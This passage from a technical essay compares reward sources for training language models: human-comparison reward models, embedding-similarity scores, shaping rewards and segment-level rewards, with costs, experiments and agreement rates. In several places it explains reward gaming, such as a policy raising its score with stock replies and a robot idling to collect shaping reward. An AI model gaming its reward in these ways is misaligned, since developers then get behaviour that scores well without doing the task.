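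| BLEU, Hugging Face version | 0.0048 s | 3 minutes |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 0.0393 s | 26 minutes |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 0.0732 s | 49 minutes |

The figure of 48 is for SacreBLEU. Chang and colleagues trained with the slower Hugging Face version, which was about eight times faster than the smaller reward model. More importantly, BLEU runs no neural network, so its speed is a poor guide to the speed of embedding scores, which require an encoder to process every output. Most encoders have far fewer than 8 billion parameters, so their speed should fall between that of BLEU and that of the reward model, depending on their size.

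The time saved is also small compared with the rest of training. All of the *BLEUBERI* experiments together took 1,357 hours on GH200 GPUs. Saving 25 minutes of scoring in a run of 40,000 outputs won't determine which reward a developer can afford.

The reward model can even be the cheaper scorer. If GPU time costs \$2 an hour, its 0.0393 seconds cost about \$0.00002, roughly half the price of embedding a 300-token answer with OpenAI's larger encoder. The embedding route's low cost therefore doesn't come from scoring.

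### Training a small scorer on frozen embeddings

The remaining term in the human formula is $T$, the cost of training the reward model. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can avoid most of this cost by keeping the language model frozen, storing one embedding for each answer, and using the comparisons to train only a small scorer on those embeddings. The scorer still learns from preferences, as an ordinary reward model does, and needs no reference answer.

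Their embeddings were lists of 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B, a small open language model. For the scorer they tried LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a three-layer neural network with fewer than 600,000 parameters. They compared both with language models that they trained as reward models in the usual way. The times cover training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000:

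| Reward model | CPU | Tesla V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | 8 s | not given |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 s | 33 s |
| GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 s |
| Gemma 2B (training only small added matrices) | not given | 4,755 s |

The compute savings accumulate when researchers repeat an experiment many times. To re-test an earlier finding that averaging several reward models reduces over-optimisation, Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 small scorers in under a day on one 128-core machine without a GPU. Evaluation also takes less compute. In one typical test, a reward model picks the best of 500 answers to each prompt. With 2,000 prompts, two datasets and three language models, it must score 6 million answers, which can take a 2-billion-parameter reward model more than 100 GPU hours. A small scorer scores a million stored embeddings in about a minute.

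The small scorers were more accurate than GPT-2 in every condition. They matched the Gemma 2B reward model on harmlessness but fell behind it on helpfulness, because Gemma 2B gained more from additional and cleaner labels. When labels were few or very noisy, the small scorers did as well or better. All of the labels came from an existing reward model, with simulated error rates from about 5% to 45%, so the experiment measures how well a scorer can reproduce another reward model's choices. People's choices may be harder to predict.

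In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar results on safety and truthfulness datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal embedding as a long list of features, most of them zero. They chose the 256 features that best separated preferred from rejected answers and trained a small scorer on them. The scorer had 0.13 million trainable parameters, against 39 to 108 million for the other methods. With Gemma 2 9B as the frozen model, it was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. But every method had only 1,000 labelled examples, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that small scorers have an advantage when labels are scarce.

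The 8 and 28 seconds exclude the time taken to compute the embeddings. For each task, Sun and colleagues had 400,000 training answers and a million test answers, and Gemma 2B had to process every one before timing began. They regard embeddings as a by-product that needs no extra computation, since a language model computes them while it writes. This is correct if the model that writes the answer also supplies the embedding, but in their experiments Gemma 2B also embedded answers written by Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, which takes an extra pass. In reinforcement learning, the policy's embeddings change as it trains, so a scorer fitted to the old ones would probably need a frozen copy of the model to embed every output.

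Sun and colleagues released their own embeddings, and they acknowledge that researchers without GPUs depend on others to publish them. They also give two arguments against their position: deep learning has often done better when training adjusts the whole network rather than a small part on top, and falling computing prices may make the savings irrelevant.

For a developer who trains one reward model, a larger objection is that the method doesn't reduce the cost of the labels, $n\,p_c$. It does reduce $T$, and sometimes $s_{\text{RM}}$.

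### A budget for 5,000 prompts

Suppose a developer trains on 5,000 prompts and samples eight outputs for each, as Chang and colleagues did, for a total of 40,000 outputs. Assume that outputs and references average 300 tokens and that a GPU costs \$2 an hour.

To use human labels, the developer buys 10,000 comparisons, as many as in Banerjee and colleagues' \$13,000 human datasets. At \$0.50 each, the price in a planning example from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they cost \$5,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model might take ten GPU hours, or \$20. The ten hours are a guess, but a fairly generous one, since Gemma 2B needed 1.3 hours on an old GPU for the same number of samples. Scoring the outputs costs \$0.87, which brings the total to \$5,021.

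For the embedding route, 5,000 references cost \$23.70 at Claude's price, and embedding them together with the outputs costs \$1.76. The total is about \$25, two hundred times less.

The next table keeps everything the same except where the comparisons or references come from.

| Reward | Cost of comparisons or references | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, human comparisons at \$1.30 | \$13,000 | \$13,021 |
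| Reward model, human comparisons at \$0.50 | \$5,000 | \$5,021 |
| Reward model, human comparisons at \$0.10 | \$1,000 | \$1,021 |
| Reward model, AI-labelled pairs at \$0.0102 | \$102 | \$123 |
| Reward model, downloaded ready-made | \$0 | \$1 |
| Embedding score, references by experts at \$10 | \$50,000 | \$50,002 |
| Embedding score, references by Claude | \$24 | \$25 |
| Embedding score, references from an existing dataset | \$0 | \$2 |

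Even at \$0.10 per human comparison, the human route costs forty times as much as the embedding route with references written by Claude. Who writes the references matters far more than the price of a human comparison. If experts write them, the embedding route becomes ten times as expensive as the human one. The two routes cost the same when a reference costs about \$1.

Most of the saving comes from replacing people with a model. Switching from human to AI-labelled comparisons cuts the cost from \$5,021 to \$123, and switching to embeddings saves only about \$97 more. Embedding scores are cheap mostly because they use text written by a language model, which a developer can also use to train a reward model.

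In practice, many developers pay for neither references nor preference labels. In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues took references from a public dataset and trained against a reward model that another team had released. A developer who can reuse such resources can choose on quality, because either option costs a dollar or two.

The number of prompts matters as well. With $k$ outputs per prompt, the two routes cost the same at

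$$m^{*} = \frac{n\,p_c + T}{p_{\text{ref}} + (k+1)\,s_{\text{emb}} - k\,s_{\text{RM}}}.$$

The embedding score is cheaper than the reward model below $m^{*}$ prompts and more expensive above it. If human comparisons cost \$0.50 each and Claude writes the references, $m^{*}$ is about a million. It falls to about 500 if the references cost \$10 each. With AI-labelled comparisons and references by Claude, it is about 25,000, which is within the range of ordinary projects.

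These estimates are based on 10,000 comparisons being enough for any number of prompts. A developer who moves into new subjects or languages will need more, although within one subject each further batch tends to help less than the one before. $T$ can also be much larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained its final models on 64 GPUs, which would cost \$128 an hour at the price assumed here. It also supplemented its human labels with many cheaper automatic ones, which lowers the average $p_c$.

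### Costs outside the formulas

Developers often need references for more prompts than they train on. Chang and colleagues got the best results from prompts on which the starting model had low BLEU scores, so they ranked 50,000 prompts and trained on the 5,000 with the lowest scores. The ranking requires a reference for every prompt, which raises the cost from \$24 to \$237 with references by Claude. With expert references at \$10 each, the cost would rise from \$50,000 to \$500,000.

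The developer also has to check that answers with high embedding scores are good. Estimating how often the scores agree with human preferences, to within about four percentage points, takes roughly 500 human comparisons. These cost \$250 at \$0.50 each, ten times the \$25 budget, or \$2,500 at \$5 each for an expert. A developer who trains on human preferences can instead set aside 500 of the comparisons already bought. For languages that existing encoders handle badly, a developer using embedding scores must also pay to adapt an encoder, as Zhang and colleagues did for Tibetan.

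Published budgets rarely include this work, because researchers do it themselves. In *BLEUBERI*, two co-authors compared 120 pairs of outputs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled 50 comparisons for each task, but the cost estimates compare only crowdworkers' pay with the cost of computing.

Training on a bad embedding score can cost much more than checking the score. If the policy learns to raise its score without improving, the developer has to find the fault, correct the reward, train again and repeat the audit. Some developers will end up buying human comparisons anyway and pay for both kinds of supervision.

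Suppose such a repair costs \$20,000, most of it for engineers' time. In the main budget, the embedding route saves about \$5,000 over human comparisons, so it is still cheaper on average if it raises the chance of a repair by less than 25 percentage points. It saves about \$97 over a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs, and an increase of half a percentage point in the chance of a repair cancels that saving.

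## Does a score for every output make learning easier?

Besides being cheaper than human labels, embedding scores have the advantage that some wrong answers score higher than others, so a policy can start learning before it has produced a right answer.

An exact check gives every wrong answer the same reward, zero. Suppose a policy gets a prompt right once in 1,000 attempts and the algorithm samples eight answers. The chance that all eight are wrong is $0.999^8$, or about 99.2%. Under GRPO, every advantage in such a group is zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. PPO has the same problem because its second network learns to predict a reward of zero, which shrinks the advantage toward zero.

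Cosine similarity gives different scores to wrong answers that would otherwise tie. If the prompt asks for the mixture of blue and yellow, "teal" should score higher than "Tuesday".

### Five tasks for GPT-2

Plashchinsky tested this in December 2025 on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He trained the 124-million-parameter version to mix colours, name antonyms and sort words into categories, and the 774-million-parameter version to copy a sentence exactly or rewrite a happy sentence as a sad one. For each task he compared the cosine reward, raised to the fourth power, with the all-or-nothing reward from a strict check. Every run lasted 100,000 episodes of one prompt and one answer each.

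| Task | Average cosine reward | Average exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colour mixing | Sharp jump, then a slow rise | Near 0, with brief spikes |
| Antonyms | Rose to 0.7–0.8 | Near 0, with small spikes |
| Categories | Rose from 0.1 to 0.35–0.5 | 0 |
| Exact copying | Rose to 0.6–0.8 | 0 |
| Happy to sad | Jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there | 0 |

The exact-match curves are flat, as expected when right answers are so rare. Plashchinsky also found that these runs were unstable. His training objective includes a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When there is no reward, this bonus and the KL penalty still change the model, which may explain why the exact-match runs on antonyms and sad sentences ended with nearly random output.

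He presents the method as "a practical alternative to RLHF-style reward modeling", meaning reward models trained on human comparisons, but none of the experiments includes such a model. A reward model would also have given every output a graded score, so these results can't show that embeddings are a better source of graded scores.

The two curves for each task also measure different things, one similarity to the reference and the other the share of answers that passed the check. Plashchinsky plots reward, entropy and KL divergence, but does not report accuracy for both models. He could have run the exact-match check on the cosine-trained model's answers, since the check was already in his code. On the copying task, a reward of 0.7 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.91, which a model could reach without ever copying a sentence exactly. He released the code but did not keep the trained models,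 so finding the accuracy requires repeating the training.

The average reward is particularly hard to interpret for antonyms. Embeddings learned from word use often place opposites close together, because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences. A policy that answers "hot" when asked for its opposite may therefore receive a fair amount of reward. Suppose every right answer receives 1 and every wrong answer has a cosine of 0.7, which becomes 0.24 when raised to the fourth power. An average reward of 0.75 then means that about two thirds of the answers are right. If the wrong answers have a cosine of 0.9, they receive 0.66 each, and the same average means that only about a quarter are right.

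The entropy curves raise doubts about the two sentence tasks. A model that copies reliably puts nearly all its probability on the next word of the sentence, so its entropy should be low. Entropy was high at the end of the copying run, which is more consistent with loose copies than exact ones. In the happy-to-sad run, entropy fell almost to zero while the reward stayed near 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.8. A perfect rewriter would also have low entropy, but low entropy combined with a reward that stopped improving suggests a stock pattern, such as "I feel sad about" followed by something from the prompt. The references were all short, sad sentences, mostly in the first person, so one pattern could come fairly close to most of them. Plashchinsky thinks the model found "a family of negative rewrites" that scored well and kept using it.

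The baseline was also weaker than necessary. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, and an answer such as "cold, of course" would fail a check that requires the single word "cold". A short round of supervised training on the references, like the one on 5,000 examples in the Tibetan work, would have taught the model the format and might have raised the exact-match reward above zero. So the experiments support the claim that a model can start learning from a graded reward when a strict check gives it no reward, but they don't show how good the resulting models were.

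### More scores, same information

A policy can learn faster from graded scores without learning any more about what people want. Each embedding score depends only on the output, the reference and the encoder, and the last two are fixed before training starts. Let $h$ stand for what people want and $z$ for the references and the encoder. Training produces outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ with scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$. For a given starting model,

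$$I(h;\, y_1, s_1, \dots, y_N, s_N) \le I(h;\, z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The right-hand side does not contain $N$. Scoring a million outputs reveals no more about human wishes than the references and the encoder already contained.

A new human comparison can provide up to one bit of information for a choice between two outputs and up to two bits for a choice among four. In practice it provides less, because people disagree and some choices are easy to predict. Scores from a trained reward model can't add to the information about human preferences in the comparisons it was trained on. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the 5,000 four-way choices contained at most 10,000 bits, and scoring 2 million outputs with the reward model did not add any. But a developer can collect new comparisons on the policy's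 latest outputs to find out whether people like them. With embedding scores, the developer would need new references or another encoder.

A well-written reference answer conveys far more than a single choice between two answers, because it shows what to include, in what order and in what tone. Cosine similarity then reduces all of this to one number.

No answer can score higher than the reference, so, as Plashchinsky acknowledges, the trained model cannot systematically outperform the model that wrote the references, at least as the embeddings measure it. An answer that explains why the sky is blue and also why it isn't violet might please readers more than a paraphrase of the reference, but would probably score lower.

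There is a partial exception when many people write references. If all embeddings have length 1 and the reward is the plain cosine, the expected reward of an output is

$$\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{out}} \cdot e_{\text{ref}}] = e_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{ref}}].$$

The best output is then the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the average reference. If the writers make different mistakes, some cancel out, and the policy could end up better than most of the writers, though mistakes they share remain. The formula also shows why stock replies score well, since a policy that ignores the prompt scores highest with the sentence closest to the average of all the references.

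### Rewards for being close

Scoring every step of a task can make a policy worse at the task. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. To guide it, a developer adds a reward after every step equal to the similarity between the camera image and the goal. This similarity is 0.9 just short of the goal and 1 at the goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. From just short of the goal, the robot gets $1 + 1 = 2$ if it finishes now and $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + \dots = 9$ if it stands still forever, so the policy with the highest total reward never finishes.

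Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such hints without changing which policy is best. Choose any function $\Phi$ that says how promising a state is, called a potential. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this example. The robot gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving back. If similarity is the potential and the potential of the final state is zero, the totals are:

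| What the robot does from just short of the goal | Goal reward alone | Similarity added at every step | Potential difference added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes now | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Waits one step, then finishes | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Waits forever | 0 | 9 | -0.9 |

The last column is the goal-only column minus 0.9, the potential at the start. This happens because the potential added on arrival in a state comes off again at the next step. Over $T$ steps everything in between cancels:

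$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential must be zero because no later step subtracts it. Otherwise, a robot that crashed right beside the goal could keep a reward for being close. With a final potential of zero, every policy loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same.

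The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that it also holds if the potential changes during training, so a developer can keep improving the potential while the policy learns. Accuracy still affects how fast the policy learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that adding $F$ has the same effect as starting the learner with $\Phi$ as its first estimate of each state's value. The learner has to correct bad estimates through experience, so better ones save time.

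Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. Rocamonde and colleagues used the plain CLIP similarity to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, a task in which the robot should stay in the pose. RoboCLIP gives its similarity reward only once, at the end of the episode, so the agent gets no extra reward for waiting.

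Plashchinsky describes the cosine reward as "semantic shaping", but the theorem does not cover it. An answer with a single score is a one-step episode. The final potential is zero, so the shaping term would be $F = -\Phi(\text{prompt})$, which is the same for every answer and can't train the policy to prefer one over another. A shaping reward is also supposed to supplement another reward, but in these experiments the cosine was the only one.

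### Credit for new progress

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often get a reward only at the end. If an agent finds the right mug, washes it and then puts it on the wrong shelf, the attempt fails and training penalises the good steps along with the bad one. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity to give some of the good steps credit. Its method, SCPO, rewards each stage of a task at most once, so an agent can't collect more reward by repeating a stage.

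The agent attempts the same task eight times. SCPO takes the longest successful attempt as the reference and compares every step of the failed attempts with every step of the reference. A step here is a short text containing the action and what the agent observed afterwards. If the similarity $M$ is at least 0.6, and the matching step lies further along the reference than any step already credited, the failed step earns

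$$\frac{M-0.4}{1-0.4}.$$

The agent earns a credit of 0.8 for a similarity of 0.88. If it goes back to the same cupboard and produces the same match, it earns nothing. The algorithm uses the credit only when it compares individual steps, and the whole attempt still counts as a failure.

Xu and colleagues added SCPO to an existing algorithm, GiGPO, and tested it on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 86.7% to 93.7% on ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 74.8% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.5 and 4.7 percentage points. The GiGPO figures come from its original paper, which used the same settings.

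Removing the rule against repeated credit lowered success on ALFWorld by 3.6 points to 90.1%. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.1 points across the three runs of the full method, so it is weak evidence for the rule. Success fell much more on two of the harder kinds of task, from 88.6% to 66.5% on tasks that involve looking at an object and from 90.9% to 77.8% on tasks with two objects to place. Both of the lower figures are close to those of GiGPO without SCPO, so nearly all of SCPO's gain on these tasks depended on the rule.

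"Progress" is a loose term here, because SCPO goes through the steps of a failed attempt in an order based on text length rather than the order in which they happened. The training software had already produced this order to balance the load across GPUs. With chronological order, success was 3.3 points lower because routine early steps used up much of the available credit.

SCPO also can't get learning started when all eight attempts in a group fail, because it then has no reference and leaves the group unchanged. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 4.1% of the ALFWorld tasks. If every attempt had that chance of success, about 72% of groups would contain no successes.

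The results provide little evidence about embedding cosines, because the similarity comes from a cross-encoder, a network that reads two texts together and returns a score without producing a separate embedding for each. Much of the matching may not even require a neural network. In a sample from early training, 74% of the credited steps had exactly the same action and observation as a step in a successful attempt, so a plain text comparison would have found them. On mathematics and code, Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement, probably because the cross-encoder could not tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

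### Dense rewards from human comparisons

Human comparisons can also supply rewards within an answer, and people don't have to label the parts. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, trained a reward model on ordinary choices between whole answers but had it score short segments. Their program starts a new segment wherever the language model was unsure which token would come next, since the words inside a phrase are usually easier to predict than its beginning. The score of an answer with $T$ segments is the average

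$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is a segment and $s_t$ is the prompt with everything written so far. This average takes the place of the single score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If three segments of an answer score 3, 2 and 1, the answer scores 2. Over many comparisons, the kinds of segment that occur mainly in preferred answers get higher scores.

They trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi3-mini, with rewards at several levels of detail. The table gives win rates in percent on two benchmarks and an average mark on a third, with language models as judges:

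| What gets a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 18.89 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole answer | 27.05 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Each sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Each segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Each token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Whole answer, scored by the segment reward model | 27.15 | 30.9 | 7.38 |

Finer rewards aren't always better. On Arena-Hard, token rewards did worse than a single reward for the whole answer. A token can be a fragment of a word, and Yin and colleagues show examples where their token-level model gives a high reward to only some of a word's letters. But with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, token rewards beat whole-answer rewards on all three benchmarks, and segment rewards did better than both.

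The best test of density itself is to compare the segment row with the last row. Both use the same human choices and the same reward model, but in the last row the policy gets only one score per answer. The win rate on AlpacaEval drops from 31.05% to 27.15%, which is about the same as the win rate with an ordinary reward model. So spreading a fixed amount of information over the answer seems to help. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the policy maximises the sum of the rewards in one case and their average in the other.

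The gain also depends on training details. Yin and colleagues adjust each segment's reward for its position in the answer, because the usual range of rewards changes from beginning to end. Without any adjustment, the model scored 19.64% on AlpacaEval, hardly better than the starting model and far below the 27.05% from training with one score per answer.

Direct Preference Optimization, which Banerjee and colleagues used in their cost comparison, also produces token rewards as a by-product. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that for the best policy $\pi^*$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

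$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is a single token and $V^*$ is the reward still expected from that point on. The left-hand side is easy to compute. For example, if training has made a token twice as likely, its score is about $0.69\beta$. The right-hand side is the token's reward plus a shaping term of the kind in the 1999 theorem, with $V^*$ as the potential and no discounting.

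Comparisons of whole answers therefore can't determine how much of the reward each token should get. If two sets of token rewards differ only by such a shaping term, the total rewards for two answers to the same prompt shift by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. The theorem guarantees that both sets lead to the same best policy.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same log ratio to the steps of mathematical solutions. They trained a scorer using only labels for whether the final answer was right. Steps are usually labelled automatically by generating several continuations from each one and counting how many reach the right answer. That method took 38.8 times as much computation as training on final answers. The scorer trained on final answers was also better at picking correct solutions from a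 set of samples, and adding step labels to its training did not improve it further. The labels came from known answers rather than human preferences, but the method also works with preference pairs.

### Tibetan, where preference labels are scarce

For a language with few speakers online, a developer may find translations and news headlines but no preference labels. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with Tibetan when they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. After brief supervised training on 5,000 examples, they used the embedding reward on about 90,000 more pairs of Tibetan and Chinese sentences. Average similarity to the reference translation rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. Training on about 15,000 further examples for headlines raised similarity from 0.58 to 0.64.

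There was no reward model trained on preferences to compare with. The alternative was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference texts directly. This option is open to anyone who has references, and it provides a signal at every token. Zhang and colleagues gave it the same data:

| Measure | Translation, fine-tuning | Translation, embedding reward | Headlines, fine-tuning | Headlines, embedding reward |
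|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| BLEU (translation) or ROUGE-L (headlines) | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Wins according to GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Score on a Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

For translation, fine-tuning was clearly better than training on the embedding reward, even on the similarity that the reward-trained model had been trained to maximise. For headlines, the judge, another language model, preferred the model trained on the embedding reward. This is plausible because an article can have many good headlines and fine-tuning treats only one as right, but no Tibetan speakers checked the judge's choices.

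The embedding reward also seems to have damaged the model's Chinese less than fine-tuning did. After translation training, the model trained with the embedding reward scored 5 points higher on the reading test than the fine-tuned one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rewarding meaning rather than exact wording. However, fine-tuning ran for three passes over the data with a learning rate 40 times as high, so larger updates could also explain the forgetting. Both final models had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.04 on Chinese text, which is some evidence against that explanation. A test with matched learning rates, or with the same reinforcement learning and a different reward, would distinguish these explanations.

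Zhang and colleagues also tried other rewards for translation. Adding a length constraint did not improve the translations and lowered the score on the Chinese reading test by about 2 points. For the other combinations, they report only the similarity to the reference. With the language check, the embedding reward reached 0.716 and BLEU reached 0.638, so the choice of reward matters, although the measure is biased towards the model trained on it. Combining BLEU and embeddings without the language check gave only 0.231, far below the 0.559 from before reinforcement learning. They attribute this to answers that mixed Tibetan and Chinese. But if the encoder had been rewarding such mixtures, similarity should have gone up, so that run may have failed for another reason.

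They also tested whether the Tibetan that the translation models had learned helped with another task, by training each model on 1,000 headlines. The model trained with the embedding reward scored higher on similarity (0.569 compared with 0.546), while the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L (0.194 compared with 0.192). A few hundred comparisons by Tibetan readers would be better evidence of which headlines were better than either score.

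## How often do embedding scores agree with human judgements?

The agreement rate measures how well a score tracks human preferences. A developer can calculate it by taking pairs of answers that people have compared and finding the share in which the preferred answer scores higher. If every pair has a winner, random guessing gives an agreement rate of 50% on average.

Chang and colleagues measured agreement rates on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. After they removed ties and very short or long texts and collected reference answers from nine models, 889 prompts remained.

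| How the score picks a winner | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 76.7% |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 77.6% |

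The paper gives the larger reward model's rate as 75.6% in the introduction but 77.6% in the detailed results. With 889 pairs, each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the difference between BLEU and the reward models is small whichever figure is right.

Chang and colleagues found that BERTScore, which compares token embeddings rather than words, agreed with human judgements about as often as BLEU when both used a single reference written by Claude. They did not test the cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings, which Plashchinsky and the Tibetan project used as a reward.

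The reference matters more than the choice between these scores. With references from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, the correlation between this length gap and agreement with human judgements was -0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that a very long reference leaves so many words unmatched that it obscures the difference between two answers.

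Length also affects BLEU directly. When an answer of $c$ words is shorter than a reference of $r$ words, a penalty multiplies its score by $\exp(1-r/c)$. With a 160-word reference, a 100-word answer keeps 55% of its score and a 130-word answer keeps 79%. Since people tend to choose longer answers, the penalty probably accounts for some of BLEU's agreement with human judgements. It can't account for all of it, because neither the penalty nor the word matching did well alone.

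### What do embeddings add?

There is no sign that embeddings added anything on these prompts. Their main advantage should be recognising a good answer that is worded differently from the reference, but this may rarely decide which answer wins when both are several paragraphs long and written by chatbots. The better answer will often share more facts, headings and technical terms with a good reference, and BLEU can count those matches. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in two languages. One answer got the higher BLEU score partly because its language labels and the "6.1" in "6.1 billion" matched the reference.

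BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look quite different. Embeddings might help there if they represent numbers well. In translation, learned scores such as COMET agree with human judgements better than BLEU does. But COMET's developers trained it on human ratings of translations, so its advantage may come from the ratings rather than the embeddings.

Chang and colleagues also put BLEU and reward model scores on the same scale and averaged them. The average agreed with human judgements more often than either score alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

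### How often do people agree with each other?

An agreement rate of 74% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree. That depends heavily on what they are judging. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a model's reply broke a particular written rule, and pairs of raters agreed 88.9% of the time. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), raters chose the more satisfying of two dialogues and agreed 65.1% of the time when neither called a tie. For persuasiveness, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found agreement of only 56.0%. All three projects also compared people with language models acting as judges:

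| What people judged | Two people | Person and model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reply break this rule? | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Which dialogue is more satisfying? (no ties) | 65.1% | 76.3% |
| Which dialogue is more satisfying? (ties allowed) | 47.4% | 59.0% |
| Which argument is more persuasive? | 56.0% | 72.0% (with the human majority) |

In the last three rows the model agrees with people more often than people agree with each other, which doesn't make it a better judge than a person. Suppose that each pair has a better answer and that each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability

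$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If two raters agree 65.1% of the time, $q$ is about 0.775. A perfect judge would agree with any one rater 77.5% of the time, more often than two raters agree with each other, because only the rater makes errors. Comparing a judge with the raters' majority or average also raises agreement, since pooling removes some of their individual errors. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, gives this warning about its own results.

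The same reasoning applies to the Arena figures. If users picked the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated to those of the scores, BLEU's 74.2% agreement would mean that it was right on about 90% of pairs, and the larger reward model's 77.6% would mean 96%. BLEU could therefore make more than twice as many errors as the reward model, although their agreement with users differs by only 3.4 points. But the mistakes may well be related, because users and scores may both favour length, and agreement would then overstate how often the scores are right.

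### Numbers, names and empty translations

An agreement rate is an average, so a score can agree with people often and still regularly miss one kind of error. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found errors that COMET regularly misses. COMET embeds the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and a small network uses these embeddings to predict the rating a person would give.

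In one study, researchers sampled 100 translations of each German or English sentence and used a score to choose the one most similar, on average, to all the others. When the score was COMET, one chosen translation changed the year a musician left a band from 1970 to 1980, and another misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". The researchers then checked by hand every number that a program had flagged as wrong. Real errors made up 4.4% of numbers with BLEU as the score, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

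Ordinary translation systems make fewer such mistakes than random sampling does, so this test gives COMET more opportunities to fail. However, reinforcement learning also samples its outputs. Human ratings in COMET's training data had not prevented the problem, and Amrhein and Sennrich only partly fixed it by retraining COMET on artificial examples of the errors.

COMET also gives odd scores to text unlike anything it was trained on. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested the 2022 version and found that an empty translation scored between 0.34 and 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for a real system. When the task was to translate English into Ukrainian, a Russian translation scored 0.807, almost as high as the Ukrainian one's 0.832. The Tibetan project added its language check to deal with a similar problem.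 The average score also depends on the training data. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German training examples, the average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

Newer encoders still handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on finding the right text when the choice depended on a number. Their average accuracy was 54%, while guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was highest on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than guessing on four-digit numbers, which include most years.

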